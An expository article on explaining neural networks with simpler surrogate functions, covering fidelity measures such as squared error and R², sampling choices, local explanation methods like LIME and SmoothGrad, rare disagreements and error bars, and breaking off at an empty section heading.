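# Interpreting a neural network by approximating it with a simpler function

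## Replacing a network f with a simpler function g

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into another number or list of numbers. The input may be the measurements in a patient's record or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output may be a probability of heart disease or a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's many internal numbers, called weights and biases. It adjusts them until the outputs on example inputs are close to the ones the designers want. These numbers stay fixed after training, so the network computes a mathematical function f that gives each input x a definite output f(x).

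Interpreting a network f means finding out how its outputs depend on its inputs. One way to do this is to find a simpler function g that gives nearly the same outputs as f and that a person can read, and then study g. Such a g is usually called a surrogate. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define this strategy as inferring an approximate, explainable model from the input-output behaviour of the original, and list other names for it, including model induction and model distillation. Engineers also use surrogates, typically to replace simulations that take hours to run, but those surrogates need to be fast rather than readable.

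### Why the weights do not explain the function

A network's weights are hard to interpret, even though anyone who has its file can print them. A network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next.

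Even small networks contain many weights and biases, and large language models have billions. For a network with d inputs, L hidden layers of W units each, and d′ outputs, *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the count as (d + 1)W + W(W + 1)(L − 1) + d′(W + 1). A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output therefore has 1,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 11,301 weights and biases.

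Besides being numerous, the weights are hard to interpret individually. A weight's effect depends on which units are active, which depends on the input and the other weights. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, add that the parameters are often abstract and have no counterpart in the real world. Different weights can also produce the same function. For example, doubling every weight and the bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged. The weights therefore reflect accidents of training as well as the function the network computes.

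There is also reason to doubt that f has a short, exact description. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), artificial intelligence is mostly concerned with functions that people compute easily but can hardly describe in elementary operations. Recognising a friend's face is one example. If anyone had known a short rule for it, a programmer could have written that rule in code instead of training a network. A network may still compute something simpler than its designers expected, but a short g will generally leave out part of f, and anyone using g needs to know how much.

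A surrogate g is simple enough for a person to work with. If g is a weighted sum of five measurements, a doctor can see which of them raise the predicted risk, compare that with medical knowledge, and estimate what the network would output for a patient with lower blood pressure. Building g requires only running f on inputs and recording the outputs, not access to the inside of f. Because f produces an output for any input, only computing time limits the number of examples available for fitting g.

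### The squared-deviation integral

"Nearly the same outputs" needs a number. The squared-deviation integral supplies one:

D(f,g) = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² p(x) dx

The difference f(x) − g(x) is the residual, the part of the network's output at x that the surrogate misses. Squaring it stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling and makes large residuals count for more, so a residual of 0.2 adds four times as much as a residual of 0.1. The factor p(x) is the weighting distribution, a probability distribution that sets how much each input counts. Because p integrates to one, the integral is the average squared difference between f and g over inputs drawn from p.

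For a real network, one estimates the integral by drawing n inputs from p, running both functions on each, and averaging the squared differences. Burkart and Huber describe surrogate fitting in this form, as a search through a set of interpretable functions for the one with the smallest average error against the black box. They give the squared deviation as a common error measure for continuous outputs. *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* (2020) instead defines the approximation error of g to f as the expected absolute distance between their outputs.

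D is never negative. It is zero when f and g agree everywhere except on a set of inputs with probability zero under p, such as a few isolated points. Where p gives no weight, g can differ from f by any amount without changing D.

If the network has several outputs, D adds up the squared differences for all of them: D(f,g) = ∫ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² p(x) dx. Errors on an output that ranges over thousands will therefore outweigh errors on one that ranges between zero and one. In that case, it is sensible to rescale the outputs first or report D for each one separately.

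The size of D also depends on the units of f. An error of 4 is large for a network whose outputs vary by 1 and negligible for one whose outputs vary by 1,000. Dividing by the variance of f removes the units and gives the R² fidelity:

R² = 1 − D(f,g) / Var(f)

Var(f) is the average squared distance of f(x) from its mean, with the same weighting p. It is also the value of D for the best constant surrogate, which always outputs that mean. R² is 1 when g reproduces all of the variation in f's output, 0 when g does only as well as this constant, and negative when g does worse.

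### A worked example: f(x) = |x|

Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. For x = 0.3 the units give 0.3 and 0, and for x = −0.3 they give 0 and 0.3. By the formula above, this network has seven weights and biases in total. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], so that p(x) = 1/2 there and zero elsewhere.

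The first candidate is a constant, g(x) = c. The average of |x| is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so D = 1/3 − c + c². This is smallest at c = 1/2, where D = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which is the variance of f.

If g can also have a slope, so that g(x) = a + bx, then D = 1/3 − a + a² + b²/3. A slope could reduce D only through a term containing the average of x|x|, which is zero because the left half of the interval cancels the right half. Any nonzero b therefore increases the error, and the best line is the flat line g(x) = 1/2, again with error 1/12. Someone who read its zero slope as a fact about the network would conclude that x has no influence on the output, even though the output depends entirely on x. The R² of 0 is a reason not to read anything into that slope.

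For a quadratic, symmetry removes the linear term again and leaves g(x) = a + cx². The averages of |x|³ and x⁴ are 1/4 and 1/5, so

D = 1/3 − a + a² − c/2 + c²/5 + 2ac/3

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = 1/2 − c/3. Putting this into the corresponding equation for c gives c = 15/16, and hence a = 3/16. The error drops to 1/192.

| Surrogate class | Best g | D(f,g) | R² fidelity |
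|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Lines | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Quadratics | 3/16 + 15x²/16 | 1/192 | 0.9375 |

The surrogate class is the set of functions from which g is chosen. In this case, the conclusion about the network depends almost entirely on that class. The same network appears not to respond to x when approximated with one class, while a function from another class appears to explain 94 per cent of the network's behaviour.

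The average also doesn't show where the quadratic fits worst, which is at x = 0. There f is 0 and g is 3/16, or about 0.19, compared with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.07. One ReLU unit switches off and the other switches on at this point, but the quadratic is smooth there, so it doesn't capture the switch.

### Fidelity and accuracy

These calculations compared g with f without using any data about the world. Fidelity is how closely g matches f, and accuracy is how closely either function matches the truth. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both for decision trees that imitate trained networks. Since their networks sort cases into classes, they measured fidelity by the agreement rate, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same class. On 303 heart-disease records, the network classified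 84.5 per cent of test cases correctly and the tree 81.8 per cent, while the two agreed on 94.1 per cent.

A tree can also match the truth more often than it matches the network it is meant to imitate. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the network was right in 90.6 per cent of test cases and the tree in 87.6 per cent, but they agreed in only 85.7 per cent. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right and the network wrong in between 5 and 6 per cent of cases. The tree is only three points less accurate than the network as a classifier, but it is weaker as a description of the network because it gives a different answer in one case out of seven.

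For interpretation, the measure that matters is fidelity. A perfect surrogate repeats the network's mistakes, as it must if people are to use it to find them. Similarly, the coefficient on blood pressure in g describes how the network uses blood pressure, which may differ from how blood pressure affects the heart. Accuracy and fidelity still constrain each other to some extent. If all errors are root mean squares over the same inputs, the error of g against the truth is at most the error of f plus √D.

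### Closeness and ease

A useful surrogate must be close to f and easier to understand than f. In *Annexe 3* of its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a surrogate as an understandable proxy that estimates the complex model well without being as opaque.

The squared-deviation integral D measures only how close g is to f. If g = f, the residual is zero at every input, so D is 0 and R² is 1. No other surrogate can score higher, but the person who wanted an explanation still has 11,301 numbers to read. D depends only on the values of g, so two descriptions of the same function receive the same D even if one is a line long and the other a thousand pages. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the related point in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description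 of the model itself.

An approximate copy of f can also be as hard to read as f itself. *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* constructs g by replacing each curved activation function in f with a chain of straight pieces. With enough pieces, g comes very close to f. Because g keeps every unit of f, it is no easier to read, though it suits the paper's purpose of measuring how complex f is.

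The quadratic in the worked example also fails on ease of understanding, since most people would rather be told that the output is the distance of x from zero than that it is about 3/16 + 15x²/16. Adding an x⁴ term lowers the error to 1/768 and raises R² to 0.984, but requires a third coefficient. Further terms never raise the error, so a search that minimises D alone will always accept the longer formula.

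The requirement that g be easy to understand therefore has to be added separately from D. The simplest way is to restrict g in advance to a class such as trees of depth four, and to minimise D within that class. Another is to trade approximation error against complexity. In *Learning simplified functions to understand*, Apolloni and Damiani (2020) use a trained network as an oracle, approximate it with polynomials, and trade the mean squared error against the number of variables and the degree. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* instead proposes constraining f, by adding a penalty during training for any network that no known interpretable algorithm approximates well. All of these approaches depend on a judgement about what people find easy to understand, and a bad judgement does not show up in D.

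### Where the approach comes from, and the order of the work

Apolloni and Damiani date the search for formal expressions in trained networks to the 1980s. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik treated this search as a learning problem and extracted decision trees with TREPAN, an algorithm that was the main contribution of Craven's doctoral thesis (1996). In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one input at a time. In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, Dong and colleagues (2021) defined interpreting a network as approximating it with an explainable model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to a network's internal computation and treats explanations of it as surrogates that must be usable for answering causal questions about the network.

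The researcher first chooses the inputs and the measure of similarity, because D has no value until p is fixed. The researcher then decides what counts as easier to understand, which determines the surrogate class, and fits g. The surrogate may be a linear or additive function, a tree, a formula, a program, or a simple replacement for a single part of a language model. The next step is to test g on inputs that were not used in the fitting. Even if g passes, f may not compute its outputs in a similar way, and this is harder to check.

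## Choosing the inputs and the measure of similarity

The weighting distribution p can determine how well the surrogate fits, even when the network and the surrogate class stay the same. The best line for |x| on [−1, 1] had an R² of 0, but on [0, 1] |x| equals x, so the line g(x) = x matches it exactly and R² is 1.

Most choices of p fall between these extremes. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are positive and 10 per cent negative, spread evenly within each half. The best line then has a slope of about 0.38 and an R² of about 0.31. The network's slope is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so the line's slope does not match it anywhere. The line's slope depends on how often negative inputs occur, so a researcher whose sample contained a different proportion of them would report a different slope for the same network.

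### Real data, uniform samples and perturbations

Real data, such as a hospital's patient records, are suited to studying how the network behaves in use, but their inputs are often correlated. Suppose the network outputs x₁, and a second input x₂ equals x₁ in every record. The surrogate g = x₂ then has an R² of 1, even though the network doesn't use x₂.

Uniform sampling over the range of each input distinguishes the two. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently between 0 and 1, D for this surrogate rises from 0 to 1/6 and its R² falls to −1. Uniform samples are therefore suitable for studying what the function does over its whole input range, including combinations of inputs that nobody has recorded.

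Most of the input combinations produced by uniform sampling may never occur in practice. With 20 inputs, a box that covers half the range of each one contains only about one uniform sample in a million. If the real cases lie in a box of that size, nearly all the samples used for the comparison fall outside it, where the training data did little to shape the network. The few coefficients of a simple surrogate may then be fitted to behaviour that no user will ever see.

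Perturbations are small changes to a single input, such as noise added to one patient's measurements or words deleted from one sentence. They help explain why the network gave a particular output for that input and what would change it. The explanation can depend on the size of the changes. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then drew 2,000 points uniformly from a circle around one input and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, as the surrogate. As they shrank the circle, the surrogate matched the network better, and the coefficient of the first feature changed from positive to negative. Two analysts who chose different circle sizes could therefore disagree about whether this feature raises or lowers the network's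 score, even if both fitted their surrogates correctly.

Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region "coverage". They recommend fitting surrogates at a range of radii instead of looking for a single right one. If two surrogates are equally close to f and equally simple, they prefer the one with more coverage because it applies to more cases. An accurate, simple surrogate can still be of little use if it covers only a tiny region.

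The inputs used to fit g don't have to follow p. *A sampling method based on highest density regions* (2025) lists four ways to choose them: sampling from the input distribution, sampling from a different distribution, optimal sampling and adaptive sampling. For most combinations of surrogate and task in its benchmark, surrogates fitted to samples designed around the regions where inputs are most concentrated were at least as accurate as those fitted to samples from the input distribution. D still has to refer to the p that matches the question, whichever inputs are used to fit g. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) adds that explanations taken from a surrogate are meaningful only within the domain where the surrogate is accurate, so any report of g should describe p.

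### Local function approximation

Many popular explanation methods contain a choice of p that their users may not notice. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight of them fit a simple function to the network around one input x₀. Their framework, local function approximation, has the following definition:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

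G is the surrogate class. Random noise ξ, drawn from a distribution Z, is added to x₀ or multiplied by it to give a perturbed input. The loss ℓ measures how far apart f and g are at that input, and E is the average over the noise. If ℓ is squared error, the average loss is D(f,g), where p is the distribution of the perturbed inputs. The definition also requires the average loss to be zero only when f and g agree on every perturbed input.

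All eight methods use linear functions for G. They differ in the perturbations and in the loss, which is either squared error or gradient matching. The gradient-matching loss is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g, where a function's gradient is the list of its slopes with respect to each input.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
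| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | x₀ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | x₀ multiplied by a random number that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to x₀ | Squared error |
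| KernelSHAP | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature at a time set to zero | Squared error on the change in output |

The proof for SmoothGrad starts from the fact that a linear g has the same gradient w everywhere. The loss is therefore the average squared distance between w and the gradient of f at the perturbed inputs. The mean minimises an average squared distance, so the best w is the average gradient of f under the noise, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks to zero, w approaches the gradient of f at x₀, which is the Vanilla Gradients explanation. Han and colleagues also compared seven of the methods, as implemented in a standard software library, with the corresponding versions of their framework. For 100 test inputs to a network that predicts life expectancy, each method and its counterpart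 gave very similar explanations.

This result helps explain why the methods often disagree. Take f(x) = |x| again, at x₀ = −0.5. Vanilla Gradients returns −1, since a small increase in x lowers the output. Gradient × Input returns 0.5, and so does Occlusion, since setting x to zero lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. Both answers are correct despite their opposite signs, because −1 describes the effect of small changes to x, while 0.5 describes the difference in output between x and zero.

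Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each g in G has a largest loss over all inputs. Let d(f, G) be the smallest of these largest losses. They show that however well g* fits f on one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

To prove this, we choose an input in the domain where g* has its largest loss. The new neighbourhood is the straight segment from x₀ to that input, with every point on it equally likely. The largest loss of g* on the segment is therefore its largest loss over the whole domain, which is at least d(f, G) because d(f, G) is the smallest value that any function in G can achieve for its largest loss. For example, if f(x) = |x| on [−1, 1], a line fitted close to x₀ = 0.5 is g(x) = x, which has no error there. Its largest squared error is 4, at x = −1, where f is 1 and g is −1. The flat line at 1/2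 has the smallest possible largest squared error, 1/4, so d(f, G) is 1/4.

The theorem rules out less than its name suggests. If f belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and one surrogate can be exact everywhere. If d(f, G) is small but not zero, the g that achieves it is close to f on every neighbourhood, so a single surrogate may still be good enough. The theorem also concerns the largest loss on the new neighbourhood, but the average loss there may be small. The proof constructs that neighbourhood for a g* that is already fixed, and the line may pass through inputs that never occur. The theorem is a good reason to choose p before fitting g, but it isn't an objection to a surrogate that is close to f on the p someone cares about.

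Researchers can also change which explanation methods do best in a test by choosing different perturbations. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the network's output changed, counting smaller changes as better. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set these features to zero, but SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added Gaussian noise instead.

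One proposed test for choosing between methods is that a method should at least recover the network f when f already belongs to G, the class of simpler functions. For a linear network with continuous inputs, the methods that add noise to the input return the network's weights. The methods that multiply the input fail the test because they return each weight times the value of its feature. Whether that is a defect depends on the question, since the product does measure how much a linear network's output would drop if the feature were set to zero. Setting features to zero has a clearer problem with periodic functions. If f(x) = sin(x) and x₀ = π, the output is zero before and after the change, so the method finds no effect.

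### Sampling near the decision boundary

For a classifier, inputs near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, may be more informative than those closest to x₀. The boundary may be some distance from x₀, and if the network gives every small perturbation the same class, a surrogate fitted to those classes can learn only that the class is constant.

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposes sampling near the classifier's decision boundary. The method draws points in a growing sphere around x₀ until it finds one that the classifier assigns to a different class from x₀. It then samples uniformly from a sphere around that point and fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs there. Laugel and colleagues criticize LIME for drawing samples from the whole input range and only afterwards giving more weight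 to those near x₀. On data in the shape of two crescents, LIME's boundaries for three widely separated points had similar slopes, although the classifier's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

They measured how closely the surrogate matched the original model within a small ball around x₀, using the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On records of credit-card customers, LIME averaged 0.67 and sampling near the boundary averaged 0.85. On tennis-match statistics, the averages were 0.85 for LIME and 0.98 for sampling near the boundary. Narrowing LIME's weighting made little difference, giving averages of 0.70 on the credit-card data and 0.83 on the tennis data.

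The classifiers in these experiments were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but the method needs only their outputs and would work the same way on a network. Its purpose is slightly different from that of ordinary perturbations. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would reverse the decision needs a surrogate that is accurate at the boundary, while a doctor who wants to know how a particular patient's predicted risk responds to blood pressure needs one that is accurate at x₀.

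### What each measure of similarity can miss

After choosing p, the researcher must also decide what counts as a small difference between f and g. For example, suppose a network outputs the probability of heart disease, and doctors act on any value above 0.5. Outputs of 0.51 from f and 0.49 from g differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite decisions, while outputs of 0.95 and 0.55 differ by 0.4 and lead to the same decision.

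| Measure | f = 0.51, g = 0.49 | f = 0.95, g = 0.55 | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0004 | 0.16 | A large error on rare inputs |
| Largest error | 0.02 | 0.40 | A smaller error on every other input |
| KL divergence | 0.0008 | 0.41 | A change of decision near 0.5 |
| Agreement rate | Disagree | Agree | A large change in confidence |
| Gradient matching | Depends on slopes | Depends on slopes | A constant added to every output |

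Minimising squared error and minimising the largest error can give different surrogates. For |x| on [−1, 1], the quadratic with the smallest D is off by 0.19 at x = 0. The quadratic that minimises the largest error is x² + 1/8, which is never off by more than 0.125, but it has a higher D (0.0073 compared with 0.0052) and a lower R² (0.91 compared with 0.94). Only the largest error limits how far off the surrogate can be on every input. Sampling cannot establish that limit, because inputs outside the sample may have larger errors.

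The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that f and g assign to the classes. If these are f₁, f₂, … and g₁, g₂, … for a given input, the divergence is the sum of fₖ log(fₖ/gₖ). Because it depends on ratios, it is much more sensitive than squared error to changes in probabilities close to zero. Changing a probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 produces the same squared error as changing one from 0.5 to 0.4901, but the KL divergence is more than 180 times as large. This is useful when the rare outcome is the one that matters, such as a dangerous drug reaction. However, the KL divergence is infinite if g gives zero probability to a class that has a positive probability under f, and one such input makes the average infinite too. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities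 and never exceeds 1.

The result also depends on whether the comparison uses probabilities or logits, the scores that a network converts to probabilities. With two classes, logits of 10 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.99999. The squared difference is 4 for the logits and almost zero for the probabilities. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) discusses this choice for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The usual training loss has a setting called temperature, and raising it makes the teacher's probabilities more even. At very high temperatures, the loss behaves like squared error on the logits and gives every class equal importance, including classes to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

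A small squared error doesn't ensure that g has slopes similar to those of f, although slopes are often what people want to read from a surrogate. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x) to f changes no output by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. Gradient matching would detect the ripple, but it determines g only up to a constant, as Han and colleagues prove, so a surrogate with perfect gradients can still give the wrong risk for every patient. Gradient matching also fails when f outputs a class label of 0 or 1, because the slope of f is then zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a constant g matches it perfectly.

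Evidence from language models suggests that two functions can produce similar outputs for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied how well an open model can stand in for a closed one. Their surrogates were other large language models and no easier to interpret, but the same measurements apply to any pair of functions. They compared eleven models on true-or-false questions. They first correlated the models' log-odds, which express how strongly a model favours one answer over the other. They then correlated the changes in those log-odds when they deleted one sentence at a time. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the changes.

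Some of the agreement on outputs also came from the mixture of questions. For one Llama model and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. Both models separated true from false, which produces a high overall correlation even if they agree much less about how confident to be within each group. Chlenski and colleagues also found that the gap between the two measures narrowed once they accounted for the correct answer, and even reversed for questions that both models answered correctly. Similarly, if p mixes very different kinds of input, Var(f) is large and a surrogate can achieve high R² fidelity just by telling the kinds apart. Reporting the measure separately for each group would expose this. Squared correlation also ignores scale and offset, so g = 10f + 3 would score 1.

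### Rare disagreements

g can score very well on average even if it is completely wrong on a small share of inputs. Suppose f outputs 0 or 1 equally often, and g gives the opposite answer on 0.1 per cent of inputs and the same answer on the rest. Each disagreement has a squared error of 1, so D = 0.001. The variance of f is 1/4, so R² = 1 − 0.004 = 0.996. The agreement rate is 99.9 per cent, but the largest error is 1, the worst possible. If the network handles a million cases a year, g gives the wrong answer on a thousand of them.

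Random testing can easily miss rare inputs on which the network and its approximation disagree. If they disagree on one input in 1,000, the probability that 1,000 independent random inputs include no disagreement is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 3,000 inputs, it is about 5 per cent. In general, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement requires about 3/r random inputs, where r is the rate of disagreement.

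In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the same difficulty in language models, which may respond safely throughout a small test and then reveal dangerous information when they handle billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and find that the largest of these grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. It may be possible to extrapolate a surrogate's largest residuals in a similar way, but their forecasts concern one model's behaviour, not the difference between two functions.

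A researcher who has some idea where the disagreements are can find one with far fewer tests by looking there. If all the errors in the example fall within a known group that makes up 1 per cent of inputs, g is wrong for 10 per cent of that group. Testing 30 members of the group then has about a 96 per cent chance of finding an error, slightly better than testing 3,000 inputs at random. To get D for the whole population, the researcher weights the error in each group by the group's share of p.

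A researcher who doesn't suspect a particular group of inputs can divide the test inputs by the value of each feature and look at the error in each part. *A differentiable machine learning small-angle X-ray scattering analysis framework for structure elucidation* (2026) tests a surrogate for a physical simulation this way, sorting 1,024 test samples into bins by one parameter at a time and reporting the median error and its spread in each bin. The error was roughly the same across the range of most parameters. This check is easy to do for any surrogate, but it can miss an error that appears only when two features take unusual values together. A median would also miss an error that affects fewer than half the samples in a bin.

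The same problem arises with a collection of local surrogates, each with its own region. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out that a few terrible explanations can produce the same average error as many mediocre ones. They instead let the user set an error threshold and measure the share of inputs whose local surrogate disagrees with the classifier more often than that. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a result of 0.02 means that 2 per cent of inputs received an explanation that is wrong for more than one in twenty similar cases.

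### Estimating the integral from samples

For almost any real network, D has to come from a sample, so it carries a sampling error. If s is the standard deviation of the n squared residuals, the standard error of their average is s/√n, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

D̂ ± 1.96 s/√n

This is the usual interval for a mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using it for language models' test scores and printing the standard error next to every score.

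For the least-squares quadratic fitted to |x|, D is 0.0052 and the squared residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.0063. Estimating D from 100 inputs gives an interval of about ±0.0012, so R² could plausibly be between 0.92 and 0.95. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that surrogate modellers usually have little data, which makes their error estimates unreliable. Someone imitating a neural network can often generate a few thousand more outputs with almost no compute.

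The interval can be far too narrow when disagreements are rare. In the example with 0.1 per cent disagreement, 37 per cent of samples of size 1,000 contain no disagreement. All squared residuals in such a sample are zero, so s is zero and the formula gives D = 0 with no uncertainty. A sample of 1,000 inputs without a disagreement actually shows that the rate is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent.

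The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Ten scans of one patient, or a hundred sentences from one document, contain less information than the same number from different sources. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats related questions as clusters and finds that the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. Chlenski and colleagues had 27,516 deleted sentences from 3,270 prompts, and they resampled whole prompts to keep sentences from the same prompt together.

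The inputs for the estimate must also differ from those used to fit g, since a flexible surrogate can match its own fitting sample by chance. This applies to local surrogates too. Han and colleagues observe that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME do not set aside any perturbations for testing, so the surrogate may overfit a small set of perturbations. Testing it on a second set drawn around the same x₀ would be enough to check.

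People outside the organisation that runs a network may be unable to check its local explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only a random collection of cases, the network's decisions on them and the local explanations supplied with those decisions. To check an explanation, the auditor needs several cases from the region it covers. The two researchers prove that the amount of data required grows as the regions shrink. In problems with many input variables, the regions are often so small that collecting enough data is impractical. If a region contains one case in a million, the auditor must collect about a million cases to see one from it. This problem largely disappears if the auditor can run the network on inputs of their own choice.

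### How close is close enough

No R² threshold establishes that a surrogate explains a network. The forum post *Dmitry's Koan* argues that one can interpret a neural network only at a stated level of precision. Its example is n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it. Such a model achieves almost all of the reduction in prediction error between an untrained network and a large Llama model, but it still predicts text worse than GPT-1, the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT models. The percentage is high only because the untrained network predicts so poorly.

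R² fidelity has the same weakness because its baseline is a constant prediction. The post proposes comparing the error with the differences between real models. If replacing part of a strong language model with a surrogate makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model two generations older, the surrogate has lost whatever separates those generations. This is more informative than reporting that the surrogate keeps 98 per cent of the improvement over random weights. The post concedes that prediction error may not be the best scale for this comparison.

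Demanding a perfect match would also be a mistake. A trained network contains noise from its data and from random choices in training, as well as memorised examples that affect only one or two inputs. The post argues that a useful interpretation should leave most of this out. This would be reasonable for a general description of a network, but not for an investigation into whether it has memorised a particular person's medical record.

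The surrogate's intended use usually gives a better tolerance. *SMRS* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for surrogate models, separates diagnostic evaluation, which compares outputs, from evaluation on the task the surrogate is for. If doctors act on a risk above 0.5 and most patients are at least 0.1 away from that value, errors below 0.1 will rarely change a decision. This tolerance can be turned into a limit on D, because the share of inputs with an error of t or more is at most D/t². Guaranteeing that at most 1 per cent of inputs have an error of 0.1 or more requires a D of at most 0.0001. For an output with a variance of 1/12, as in the |x| example, that means an R² of at least 0.9988. The bound is cautious, and counting the large errors in a test sample will often show that a higher D is acceptable.

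Agreement rates also need a baseline, because two accurate classifiers often agree even if neither imitates the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models that are right 55, 75 and 95 per cent of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 per cent of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70 per cent. This difference follows from the models' accuracies and doesn't show that the middle model is a better copy of the strongest.

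Given their reported accuracies, Craven and Shavlik's network and decision tree for heart-disease records would have agreed on about 72 per cent of cases if their errors were independent. They actually agreed on 94.1 per cent. On the DNA task, the figures are about 81 and 85.7 per cent, so most of the agreement there could come from accuracy alone. Errors are seldom independent, because some cases are hard for every classifier, so Stanton and colleagues use a stricter control. They train a second student in the same way from a different teacher, then check whether the first student matches its own teacher better than the second student matches that same teacher.

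Some tolerances may be unreachable. Stanton and colleagues trained students with exactly the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. Agreement exceeded 99 per cent for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, given enough examples, but stayed far below that for a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, mainly because the training procedure failed to find the matching weights. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement always fell short of 100 per cent. If a carefully fitted surrogate still misses the tolerance, a researcher can narrow p, so that the explanation covers fewer inputs, or allow a larger surrogate class, which usually makes g harder to read.

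## Deciding whether g is easier to understand than f

A larger surrogate class can bring g closer to f, but past some size g no longer helps anyone understand f. However small D is, g interprets f only if a given reader can use g to do something they could not do with f alone, such as predict the network's output for a new case, find inputs on which it goes wrong, or foresee how the output will change if one measurement rises.

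Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, give the example of a network that was very good at telling malicious software from ordinary code, but was later found to rely mainly on programmers' comments, which were missing or badly written in the malware. That one-sentence finding can itself serve as a surrogate for the network. Someone who has read it can predict the network's answer for a new file and see how to fool the network by writing better comments.

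### The reader and the task

We can decide whether g is easier to understand than f only for a particular reader and task. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues turn this dependence into a number. They choose a target, which may be a person or a simple model such as a linear one, and measure its error on a task before and after it receives information from the complex model. The procedure that supplies the information is δ-interpretable if

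error after ≤ δ × error before

Suppose a doctor's guesses of a network's risk score are off by 0.20 on average, and by 0.05 after an hour with g. Then δ is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A δ above 1 would mean that g made the doctor's guesses worse. The target also has to stay in the same class of models throughout. A linear target can change its weights but can't start using products of inputs, so information about those products is useless to it. The equivalent for a person is an explanation in terms they don't know and have no time to learn.

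The definition does not specify the task. In one experiment, information from a random forest improved a linear model's predictions of how pleasant people find a smell. This shows that the linear model learned something about smells, but not necessarily about the random forest. To show that a reader has learned something about f, the task has to be about f, such as predicting f's output, including on inputs where f is wrong.

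### Low error, then low complexity

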